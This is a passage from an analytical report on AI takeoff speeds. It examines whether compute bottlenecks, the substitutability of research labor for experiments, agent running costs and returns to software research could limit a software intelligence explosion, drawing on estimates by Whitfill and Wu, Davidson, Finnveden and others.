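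How much research agents can do with a fixed supply of chips depends partly on whether small experiments predict what will work in large models. If they do, thousands of agents can test ideas with little compute and save the large runs for the best ones. The skeptics doubted that small experiments are such a reliable guide. For example, reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning might have shown no benefit in a model as weak as GPT-2, which would almost never have reached a correct answer to learn from. Other participants cited comparisons in which newer algorithms beat older ones at both small and large scale. Both can be true, since an improvement may be visible in a small model but help a large one much more. In that case, small experiments would be good for rejecting bad ideas but poor for finding the most important ones, and agents would still have to compete for the large runs.

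## Statistical estimates of whether research labor can replace experiments

Cheap agents can speed up research only as far as their labor can make up for a shortage of experiments. If the elasticity of substitution between labor and experiments is well below 1, a company whose agents cost almost nothing still has to wait for its chips to run experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first attempt to estimate this elasticity from data on AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They got two estimates from the same data, one far above 1 and the other close to zero.

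### A production function for AI research

Whitfill and Wu write *A* for the quality of a company's algorithms, meaning how much the company can do with a given amount of computation. Research improves *A* at the rate

**dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ**

Here *K* is experiment compute, *L* is research labor and *θ* is a constant. *F* combines *K* and *L* into total research effort using the same constant-elasticity formula that gives the best split of compute, and *γ* is the weight on compute. The exponent *λ*, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. With a *λ* of 0.8, doubling research effort makes improvement 74% faster. The exponent *φ* is for the effect of past progress on future progress. If *φ* is below 1, each further percentage point of improvement takes more effort than the last.

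Whitfill and Wu then suppose that someone invents an AI that can do everything a human researcher does. Labor becomes

**L = H + A × I ÷ c**

where *H* is the number of human researchers, *I* is inference compute, and *c* is the compute needed to run one copy of the AI. When *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies, which then improve *A* further. The number of people and the stock of chips stay fixed.

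Once the copies far outnumber the people, *A* improves at a rate proportional to some power of *A*. If that power is 1, each doubling of *A* takes as long as the one before. If it is lower, each doubling takes longer. If it is higher, each doubling takes less time, and growth becomes explosive. The power depends on the elasticity:

| Elasticity | Power of *A* | Example with φ = 0.4, λ = 0.8, γ = 0.45 |
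|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ | 1.2, so progress accelerates |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ) × λ | 0.84, so progress slows |
| Below 1 | φ | 0.4, so progress slows |

If the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is above 1, research effort eventually grows in proportion to labor, even if the company never runs more experiments. At exactly 1, extra labor still helps, but it helps less the greater the weight on compute. Below 1, the fixed supply of compute caps research effort, so extra copies eventually add nothing. An explosion would then require a *φ* above 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible because a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

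An explosion can also be hard to reach in the middle case, where the elasticity is 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate from research budgets that compute has a weight of about two thirds. In this case, that weight cuts the effect of extra labor to a third, which puts all of their estimates below the threshold for an explosion.

### How budgets can reveal the elasticity

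Whitfill and Wu assume that a company buys the cheapest mix of labor and compute that gives it the research effort it wants. Let *w* be the wage and *r* the price of compute.

1. In the cheapest mix, as in the best split of chips, the last dollar spent on compute adds as much research effort as the last dollar spent on labor.
2. With the constant-elasticity formula, this means that γ × K^(−1/σ) ÷ r = (1 − γ) × H^(−1/σ) ÷ w.
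3. Solving for the ratio of compute to labor gives K/H = (γ/(1 − γ))^σ × (w/r)^σ.
4. Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line whose slope is the elasticity:

**ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant**

When wages double relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises by 41% if the elasticity is 0.5, doubles if it is 1, and quadruples if it is 2. Whitfill and Wu count only people as labor because they assume that AI did no research before 2025.

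Raw compute may be the wrong thing to count, though. As frontier models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. In a second version of the model, the input is therefore the number of near-frontier experiments that a company can run:

**E = x × K ÷ T**

*T* is the company's training compute, and *x* measures how far researchers can shrink an experiment and still trust the result. If experiments at a thousandth of full scale are reliable, *x* is 1,000. A near-frontier experiment gets more expensive as *T* grows, even if each calculation gets cheaper. The same derivation now gives

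**ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln(T) + constant**

### Opposite answers from the same data

The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They contain 27 company-years, 11 of them from DeepMind. For the price of compute, Whitfill and Wu used the rental price of the chips that each company was probably using, adjusted for their speed. They also repeated the analysis in several ways:

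| Version of the analysis | Elasticity, raw compute | Elasticity, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| From 2020 on | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

An elasticity can't be negative in this model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Allowing for guesswork in the data, the 95% intervals for the main results run from about 1.3 to 3.9 for raw compute and from below zero to 0.7 for near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu describe the other versions as qualitatively similar. That slightly overstates the robustness of the raw-compute result, since one change in how they calculated prices moved that estimate to just below 1.

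The same history can produce both answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose compute becomes four times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by using 36 times as much compute per employee. For every dollar of pay, it now spends nine times as much on compute as before. Such a large shift toward the cheaper input suggests that compute and labor are easy to substitute for each other, and the slope is ln(36) ÷ ln(4), or about 2.6.

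Now suppose that the company's frontier training runs also grew 36-fold. It can run exactly as many near-frontier experiments per employee as before, but each one costs nine times as much relative to a wage. If it still buys the same number per employee, it doesn't seem able to replace experiments with labor, so the elasticity is zero.

### Problems with the estimates

Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for experiment compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. If the ratio were always wrong by the same factor, only the constant would change, but a ratio that changed over time could bias both results. For OpenAI in 2024 alone, the ratio of research to training compute could be anywhere from 1:3 to 9:1, depending on what counts as training.

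This assumption is a bigger problem for the second result. If experiment compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. Training compute then appears on both sides of the equation, so the regression can only test whether companies with a given amount of training compute employed fewer people when labor was expensive relative to compute. They did not, but this is a poor test of whether people can replace experiments.

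The other data are also rough. Whitfill and Wu took average pay from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and relied on job advertisements, salary websites and news reports for the rest. The headcounts include people who do no research. A reader calculated that the study's method puts the cost of OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 at about $30 million, although the company spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024.

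When investors become more optimistic about AI, a company may buy more chips and bid up researchers' pay. Compute per employee and wages then rise together, which would look like substitution in the regression. To reduce this problem, Whitfill and Wu used local pay for skilled workers, which an AI company can hardly influence, to predict the ratio of wages to compute prices. The estimates barely changed, to 2.77 and 0.13. But compute use, pay and chip performance all rose over the decade, so it is still hard to separate cause and effect from shared trends.

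Companies may not have been able to buy the cheapest mix of researchers and chips. New researchers need managers and training, so a fast-growing company may buy chips because it can't absorb more people. Some companies also got chips through investment deals instead of paying the market price.

One statistical reason to prefer the second result is that adding training compute to the equation lowered the slope from 2.58 to about zero. If raw compute were the right input, the slope should not have changed. In an early version of the work, Whitfill and Wu leaned toward the second model for this reason, though they warned that an added variable can also make an estimate worse if both models are wrong. A year later, both co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which calls their earlier findings "inconclusive".

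### How labor might stretch scarce compute

Estimates for other industries mostly suggest that labor and physical capital are complements. Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, discusses them in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Converted to elasticities, they run from about 0.45 to 0.87, with 0.7 for American manufacturing. Any value below 1 puts a ceiling on how much faster extra labor can make research when compute is fixed. This table gives labor and compute equal weights:

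| Elasticity | Speed with 100 times the labor | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0x | 2.0x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 0.71 | 3.9x | 4.9x | 5.5x | 5.7x |
| 0.83 | 6.0x | 10x | 20x | 32x |
| 1 | 10x | 32x | 316x | none |

Davidson thinks the elasticity for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1, mainly because he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible. With unlimited labor, a company could choose better ideas, design each experiment more carefully, run it at a smaller scale and stop it as soon as the result was clear. A washing machine factory has no equivalent of a smaller experiment. Davidson's view of the ceiling is a judgment about the elasticity in another form, so it isn't independent evidence. But the ceiling is easier to discuss with researchers, who can say what they would do with more help.

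If he is right, a shortage of compute would matter much more late in a takeoff than at the start. With 100 times the labor, an elasticity of substitution of 0.83 gives a 6x gain, compared with 10x for an elasticity of 1. With 100,000 times the labor, the gains are 20x and 316x. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, better software could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

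Standard estimates also count workers without adjusting for how good they are. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. METR's NanoGPT speedrun gives some evidence that quality matters, since agents with plenty of chips soon ran out of good ideas. More agents of the same quality might have added little, while better ones could have learned more from the same experiments.

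Davidson also argues that better algorithms let a fixed number of chips run more experiments on models of a given ability. If *A* multiplies both the number of experiments and the number of AI researchers, total research effort grows in proportion to *A*. The condition for an explosion is then φ + λ > 1, whatever the elasticity, and the invented values in the first table give a sum of 1.2 even in the bottom row.

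In Whitfill and Wu's second model, better algorithms don't reduce an experiment's compute relative to a frontier run, because the company also uses them in its frontier models. An experiment at 1% of frontier scale still takes 1% of the compute of a frontier run. A company could avoid this for a while by not training larger models and using each gain in efficiency to run more experiments. It could then develop very efficient algorithms before scaling up again, provided that what it learned still held for larger models.

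Davidson adds that over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The world can therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments than it used to, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence against an elasticity close to zero, but weaker evidence about the exact value, because the number of researchers also grew and the leading companies took a rising share of the chips.

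### Whether small experiments predict large ones

The value of cheap labor therefore depends heavily on *x*, the factor by which researchers can shrink an experiment. A fixed *x* does not change Whitfill and Wu's conditions. But if agents learn to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments, *x* can rise along with the size of training runs, and the agents can keep getting useful results from a fixed number of chips. For this reason, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

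*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that small experiments can be useful. They studied scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a language model's error from its size and the amount of training data. Other researchers had found these laws unreliable for models with fewer than about 100 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues fitted a law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models of up to 268 million.

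The law worked only after an extensive search for good training settings, such as the learning rate. Four or 16 combinations of settings per model size were too few to estimate it reliably. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The smallest models train in under an hour on one chip, so 256 runs would cost at most about $700 at October's H100 price. Agents could easily do this repetitive work.

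Lourie and colleagues then used small models to work out where to put a language model's normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network within a workable range. The experiments led to the same answer that the field had taken years to reach. But small errors grew when the researchers extrapolated exact scores, so experiments like these are better at showing which design will perform better than at showing how large the difference will be. Their largest model was also only about 1/2,500 the size of DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model, and they already knew the right answer when they designed the test.

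Other results show that tests on small models can mislead. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared methods for improving a model after its main training. Among the five methods tested at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, SimPO did worst on the smaller model, which got 39% of school mathematics problems right, and best on the larger one, which got 86%. A company that had tested only the smaller model would have rejected the best method. But part of the reversal came from how neatly the models formatted their answers, and on harder mathematics problems the methods hardly differed at 1.5 billion parameters.

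Several small tests can sometimes correct a misleading result from a single small test. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026) describes a film recommendation model in which adding each film's genre hurt performance in a small test but improved it with the full training data. The effect changed predictably with the amount of data, so a series of small experiments could have revealed the benefit in advance.

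The difficult cases are improvements that do little until a model is large. According to Chan and colleagues, the transformer design behind today's language models gives large gains at high training compute but relatively small ones at low compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for the main stage of training improved about 2.5x a year at frontier scale but only 1.5x a year at small scale. If companies had stopped building larger models, they might have missed much of this progress.

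A more hopeful explanation for the same pattern is that companies expected to train ever larger models, so they had good reason to look for methods that work at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers with a fixed supply of compute might instead find methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Past progress cannot show how well this would work, because no leading company has had to try it.

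### What AI researchers expect

Interviews give a second kind of evidence, based on people's experience of running experiments. In March 2024, Forethought asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, all with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast. This is 900 times as much labor. The copies used no compute that experiments needed, and the company's compute kept growing at its usual rate. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) lists the answers:

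| Researcher | Overall pace of AI progress | Speed-up in experiments from running them at smaller scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years' progress in 4 or 5 years | 5% |
| 2 | 5 years' progress in 18 months | more than from fixing all bugs (1.5x to 2x) |
| 3 | 60 years' progress in 3 years | 10x |
| 4 | 10 years' progress in 3 or 4 years | "massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | 10 years' progress in 1 or 2 years | 15% to 20% |

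Most of them said the main constraint was the time needed to run experiments, and one said that experiments were already waiting for chips. They expected bigger gains for small experiments, where writing the code is often the slowest part. But one warned that some methods work only on large models. For example, training a chatbot on human feedback might not have improved GPT-2.

Forethought summarized the overall estimates as 2 to 20 times the normal pace. If labor and compute have equal weights and labor rises 900-fold, a speed-up of 2 implies an elasticity of about 0.5, and a speed-up of 20 implies about 0.93. This range is entirely below 1 and agrees with neither of Whitfill and Wu's main results. It overlaps with Davidson's range only near the top. The true elasticity could be somewhat higher than these answers imply, because much of the extra labor may go to duplicated work.

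The sample is only five people, whom Forethought found through its own professional contacts. It thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The interviews also took place before companies had useful research agents. The scenario assumes that the copies don't compete with experiments for chips, and agents that did would give a smaller speed-up.

### What data would settle the question

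Cunningham and colleagues recommend that AI companies randomly vary how much labor and experiment compute their teams get. They expect this test to be expensive, and suggest using AI labor instead of human labor to reduce the cost. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Doubling labor would probably be too small a change to distinguish a low elasticity from a high one. With equal weights, it makes research 1.33 times as fast if the elasticity is 0.5 and 1.46 times as fast if it is 2, and managers couldn't reliably judge such a small difference. With ten times the labor, research would be 1.8 and 4.3 times as fast. A company can't easily hire ten times as many people for one project, but it can run ten times as many agents, so the best opportunity for this experiment may have come only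 recently. The result would apply to the agents used, and better ones might get more from the same chips.

Ho and Whitfill also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Testing this at the frontier requires a frontier-sized training run, which only a few companies can afford. Those companies already have some of the evidence, since they test ideas at several scales before a large run. A list of the ideas they tried, the size of each test, and which ideas still helped in the final model would show how *x* has changed over time.

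More detailed company data would also help. Whitfill and Wu's method requires separate yearly figures for experiment compute, training compute and research staff. From 2025 on, it also requires figures for the compute used by research agents, which now count as labor. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to agents for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for what any leading company spends on such work. Without these data, people who model takeoff have to assume an elasticity or leave experiments out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves them out, while acknowledging that they could be a strong complement to labor.

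## How a cost gap turns into a delay

Agents can make up for scarce experiments only if companies can afford them. If the first AI able to do all of an AI researcher's work costs far more than the researcher, most of its effect will be delayed until the cost falls.

### The delay formula

Let *R* be the cost ratio when such an AI first exists, and let *f* be the factor by which the cost of the same work falls each year. After *t* years, the cost ratio is R ÷ f^t. The agent costs the same as the researcher when this equals 1, so f^t = R. Taking logarithms of both sides gives t × ln(f) = ln(R), or

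**delay in years = ln(initial cost ratio) ÷ ln(yearly factor of price decline)**

An agent that starts out costing 100 times as much as a human reaches the same cost after 2 years if its price falls tenfold a year, and after about 4.2 years if its price falls threefold a year.

| Initial cost ratio | Prices fall 3x a year | 5x a year | 10x a year | 20x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.4 years | 1.0 years | 0.8 years |
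| 100 | 4.2 years | 2.9 years | 2.0 years | 1.5 years |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 4.3 years | 3.0 years | 2.3 years |

Each tenfold increase in the initial cost adds the same amount of time to the delay, which is one year if prices fall tenfold a year. A forecaster can therefore be badly wrong about the initial cost and still estimate the delay fairly well.

The formula assumes that the agent's whole cost falls. If the agent wastes chip time on bad experiments, and that waste always costs half as much as the researcher, the rest of the agent's cost has to fall about 200-fold instead of 100-fold, which takes 2.3 years at a tenfold yearly decline. If the waste always costs as much as the researcher, the agent never matches human cost, however cheap its tokens become.

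### Which rate of decline applies

The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score typically falls 5x to 10x a year. At that rate, a hundredfold cost gap closes in two to three years. Prices of new abilities fall faster at first. If the rate of decline slowed steadily from 75x a year to 4.7x over two years, in line with Roodman and Bye's figures, the gap would close in about 1.4 years.

But a company running its own agents doesn't pay the early premium on new abilities, so its costs probably fall more slowly. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms and cheaper chips together lower the cost about 4.6x a year. At that rate, the delay is three years. If the company can't get more chips, only better algorithms lower its costs, by about 3x a year, and the delay is 4.2 years.

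Demand for chips could slow the decline further. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimates that demand for tokens is growing roughly tenfold a year and may outpace supply, which would raise the price of frontier models. If each year chip rents rose by 50% and algorithms improved threefold, the cost of a task would only halve annually. A hundredfold gap would take 6.6 years to close.

In *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, Ryan Greenblatt expects a much faster decline in cost. He estimates that GPT-4o mini, which came out roughly a year and a half after GPT-4, was about as capable overall and 100 times cheaper, so the cost fell about 20x a year. He admits he picked a striking example, but thinks faster AI research will more than make up for this.

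When a reader asked how long agents would stay expensive, Greenblatt answered that three months or less seemed plausible. In his scenario, agents start at ten times the cost of humans, and to close that gap in three months, their cost would have to fall at a rate of 10,000x a year. That is far faster than even the 900x a year in Epoch AI's price records, so his answer depends on AI speeding up research enormously. At 20x a year, closing the gap would take about nine months.

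### Why companies may not wait for equal cost

A company may be willing to pay more for an agent than for a researcher. If it will pay up to *p* times the human cost, the delay is ln(R ÷ p) ÷ ln(f). If *p* is 5, the delay for a hundredfold cost gap (R = 100) shrinks from 2 years to 1.3 if agent costs fall tenfold a year (f = 10), and from 4.2 years to 2.7 if they fall threefold a year (f = 3).

One reason to pay more for an agent is that it could finish sooner. A researcher works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. An agent that works around the clock at the same hourly pace could finish a researcher's six-month project in six weeks, unless it has to wait for experiments. Agents may also get more done per hour.

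Top researchers are also scarce and expensive. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon* puts AI researchers' pay at a few hundred thousand to a few million dollars a year. An agent that costs 100 times as much as a $120-an-hour engineer costs $12,000 an hour, but that is only eight times the cost of a researcher who earns $3 million a year, or $1,500 an hour. The delay before the agent costs no more than that researcher is 0.9 years if its cost falls tenfold a year and 1.9 years if it falls threefold a year.

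A shortage of chips, by contrast, tends to lengthen the delay. Inference Magazine quotes a Google DeepMind researcher's guess that ten times the compute would make the Gemini program about five times as fast. The magazine argues that a company should run no copies of an AI researcher whose ideas are only as good as those of its best people, because every copy takes chips from experiments. That is too strong, because agents can also save chips, but agents may have to become much cheaper than people before a company wants many of them.

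### If agents are cheap from the start

The first AI able to do all of a researcher's work could also cost less than the researcher. The main question is then how much research a budget can buy:

**researcher-years = yearly budget ÷ (hourly human cost × hours per year × cost ratio)**

A researcher who works 2,000 hours a year at $120 an hour costs $240,000, so $1 billion a year buys about 4,200 researcher-years. The same budget buys about 139,000 at 3% of that cost, as in the analysis of METR's successful software runs, and about 1,400 at the $350 an hour that Ord calculated for o3.

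| Cost ratio | Researcher-years for $1 billion |
|---|---|
| 100 | 42 |
| 10 | 417 |
| 1 | 4,167 |
| 0.03 | 138,889 |

By the delay formula, moving down this table from a ratio of 100 to 0.03 takes 3.5 years if prices fall tenfold a year and 7.4 years if they fall threefold. Agents could therefore stay scarce for a year or more after they match human cost.

A company may not be able to spend the whole budget at the starting price, since buying that much chip time could raise rental prices. The 3% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the cost ratio for all of a researcher's work.

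### From training compute to copies

According to an older argument, the first human-level AI would be plentiful almost immediately, because training a model takes far more computation than running it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky assumes that such an AI takes 10^30 arithmetic operations to train and 10^14 operations a second to run. The computation used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for a year.

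Lukas Finnveden gives a more general version in *Before smart AI there will be many mediocre or specialized*. Let *p* be the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

1. Generating one token takes *k* × *p* operations, where *k* is a constant.
2. Companies train larger models on more text. If they use *m* tokens per parameter, the model trains on *m* × *p* tokens.
3. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating one, so the whole run takes 3 × *k* × *m* × *p*² operations.
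4. If training lasts *N* seconds, the chips perform 3*kmp*²/*N* operations a second. Dividing by *k* × *p* gives the number of tokens they could generate afterward:

**tokens per second = 3 × m × p ÷ N**

Doubling a model's size quadruples the compute needed to train it but only doubles the compute needed to run it, so the chips that trained a larger model can generate more tokens with it. If a model with 10^14 parameters were trained for a year on 20 tokens per parameter, its training chips could then generate about 200 million tokens a second with it.

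If human-level AI needs less training than that, companies can run it on many chips that weren't used to train it. Finnveden assumed that a quarter of the world's AI chips at the time would run such a model, and calculated that they would produce a rough minimum of 23 million tokens a second. That is enough for about 500,000 copies running at 50 tokens a second each. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

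Inference Magazine objects that a company needs its training chips for the next model. This is a fair point, but it changes the numbers only moderately. If agents get a tenth of the chips that trained them, Karnofsky's 300 million copies become 30 million. The amount of computation each copy needs matters much more. If matching a researcher takes 10,000 times as much computation as Karnofsky assumed, the 30 million become 3,000.

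### Many mediocre AIs or a few brilliant ones

Finnveden concludes that many mediocre or specialized AIs should transform research before brilliant ones exist. If the world had 20,000 AI researchers and each token were worth one second of a researcher's thought, 23 million tokens a second would do more than a thousand times as much work as all of them together. AI should therefore overtake people's total contribution earlier, when a token is worth only about a thousandth of a second of a researcher's thought. At that stage, AI would make up for weaker thinking by reasoning at length, dividing work into small pieces, and generating many solutions before choosing one.

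This assumes that quantity can replace quality. If it can't, people will keep doing most of the important research until AI becomes good enough to take over by a wide margin. Finnveden acknowledges this possibility.

Greenblatt argues that reasoning models could reverse the order. If a company can make a model smarter by spending much more on each task, the first AI to match top researchers may be expensive and scarce. He imagines a company with $15 million of compute an hour and agents that cost $3,000 an hour, ten times as much as a human expert. The company would get 5,000 hours of expert-level work every hour. Because people work only about a quarter of the time, this equals roughly 20,000 human experts, far below Karnofsky's hundreds of millions. Reaching even that number would take all of the company's chips, and a tenth of them would provide the equivalent of only 2,000 experts.

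Finnveden replied that a model that reasons for a very long time is still combining many mediocre thoughts, so part of the disagreement is about words. The difference still matters for cost, because a company that needs a million tokens for each good idea can pursue fewer ideas at once.

Agents in 2026 partly fit both descriptions. OpenAI's researchers ran several at a time and still had to correct much of their work, as Finnveden's argument would suggest. The cost of achieving record benchmark scores also rose, which supports Greenblatt's view of the frontier.

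### Davidson's 2023 takeoff model

Tom Davidson built the best-known model of takeoff from this period for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measured takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson treated the step from there to AI far beyond human ability separately, and expected it to take less than a year.

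In the model, progress is growth in effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Davidson guessed that training an AI to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one to do 20% of them, though he considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. The length of takeoff depends on how fast the effective compute used in the largest training run grows across this gap.

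As AI takes over more tasks, growth speeds up. If AI does half the tasks in a field, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. Running more AI on the automated half can raise output further, to as much as eight times the original level in Davidson's best guess.

| Version of the calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, no help from AI | 8 years |
| Full model, no help from AI | 12 years |
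| Full model, with AI automating research and the economy | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 runs with randomly drawn assumptions | 3 years |
| The same, with much lower training requirements | 1.7 years |

Davidson mostly set aside the cost of running AI. His full *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. Renting that much computing power cost roughly $10 an hour at the time, so the report concludes that AI would be cheaper than people as soon as it could do their work. In a footnote, Davidson allows that demand could raise chip prices, and that the first AI to do a valuable task might start out very expensive.

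In Davidson's model, expensive AI could arrive early because a company could train a smaller AI and run it for longer on each task. For example, running an AI for 100 times as long might make up for a training run that was ten times too small. Davidson thought such trades could shrink the training run needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000. In his best guess, this brought full automation forward by about five years.

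The effect of extra thinking on the length of takeoff depends on which tasks it helps with. If it lowers the training needed for full automation a hundredfold but leaves the 20% threshold unchanged, the gap shrinks from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of 100. The simple calculation then gives a takeoff of two to three years instead of eight. If extra thinking lowers both thresholds by the same factor, takeoff starts earlier but lasts about as long.

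This trade also means that a high initial cost may reflect capable agents arriving early rather than affordable ones arriving late. By Finnveden's formula, a training run ten times smaller produces a model about 3.2 times smaller. Using 100 times as many tokens then costs about 32 times as much per task, which raises Davidson's $10 an hour to about $320, or 2.6 times the cost of a $120-an-hour engineer. If costs fall tenfold a year, the agent costs the same as the engineer after five months. If the company instead waits until it can afford the larger training run, the wait is about 11 months, assuming effective compute grows 12-fold a year.

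*Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a later revision of Davidson's original model, raised the yearly growth from roughly 2.5-fold to 12-fold. Crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes about 10 years at a constant 2.5x a year and 3.7 years at 12x. The revision's average forecast for full automation is around 2030, while Davidson's median was 2043.

Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* later described another consequence of the trade, which is that doubling total compute can quadruple output. Twice the compute for running a model lets twice as many copies work, and twice the training compute can make each copy more productive. Large companies could therefore get more work from each chip than small ones. But output here means the amount of work, and doubling research work seldom doubles progress.

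### Duplicated effort and steps that have to wait

Researchers who work in parallel often try the same things. If 100 researchers each pick one of 100 equally promising ideas at random, together they will try only about 63 of the ideas. A thousand researchers would almost certainly try all 100, so ten times the labor covers only about 1.6 times as many ideas.

Models of research usually represent this with the exponent *λ* from Whitfill and Wu's equation. If agents cost 3% as much as human researchers, a company gets 33 times as many researcher-years for its money. If experiments keep up, progress is about 17 times as fast with a *λ* of 0.8 but only about six times as fast with a *λ* of 0.5. In Davidson's model, the loss from parallel work was the third most important influence on the speed of takeoff, after the two assumptions about training requirements.

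Copies of one model may duplicate more work than people do, because their shared training tends to give them similar ideas. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong project, agents without assigned directions soon settled on the same few approaches. But copies may also be easier to coordinate. Finnveden points out that a model can read a long text almost instantly, so ten copies could explore ten approaches and then each quickly read everything the others had written, which would take people days.

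Even perfectly coordinated copies can't do every step at once. An agent that has to write a million tokens, each depending on the last, takes about five and a half hours at 50 tokens a second. Adding copies doesn't shorten this, but faster chips do. At 1,000 tokens a second, which some specialized chips already reach at a higher cost per token, the same work takes 17 minutes.

Experiments can force much longer waits. If each new model takes three months to train, and researchers need its results before they can design the next one, a company can finish at most four generations a year, whether it runs 4,200 agents or 139,000. Extra agents can still make each generation a bigger improvement or find a way to train it in less time.

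## Models of self-sustaining acceleration

Replacing researchers with agents could greatly speed up AI research without causing a software intelligence explosion. Economists and AI researchers have built several models of when such an explosion would occur, and the models differ in how much the cost of running agents matters.

### Returns to software research

The simplest models depend mainly on one number, the returns to software research, or *r*. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. If doubling that total makes software four times as efficient, *r* is 2.

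Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use an invented example to explain why 1 is the threshold. At first a company's chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months for the first and four need four and a half months for the second, so progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, so progress is speeding up. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if the work needed for each doubling grows by less than the research force, which doubles each time, and slows if it grows by more.

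For a given *r*, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, so

**length of a doubling ÷ length of the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2**

This ratio is below 1 when *r* is above 1. In the notation of Whitfill and Wu, *r* is λ/(1 − φ), so the threshold is the same as φ + λ > 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month:

| Returns (*r*) | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the next four doublings |
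|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 41, 55, 74 and 100 days |
| 1 | the same | 30 days each |
| 1.07 | 4% shorter | 29, 28, 27 and 25 days |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days |

Progress can be fast even below the threshold. With an *r* of 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in the first year. If *r* is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days, software efficiency doubles about 30 times in the first year, which Eth and Davidson equate to five years of progress at the 2025 rate. An *r* only slightly above 1 produces a very gradual explosion. At 1.07, the doubling time halves after about 15 doublings, by which point software is 40,000 times as efficient.

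At an *r* of 3, the formula gives infinite progress after about 12 weeks. Infinite progress is impossible, so *r* has to fall as software approaches the best the chips can run. Nobody knows how far away that limit is.

### Estimates of the returns

The usual way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In image recognition, the computation needed for a given result halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. If the total amount of research had doubled every 12 months, *r* would have been 12/9, or about 1.3. The data come from human researchers, so the estimate applies to agents only if they would run out of good ideas at the same rate.

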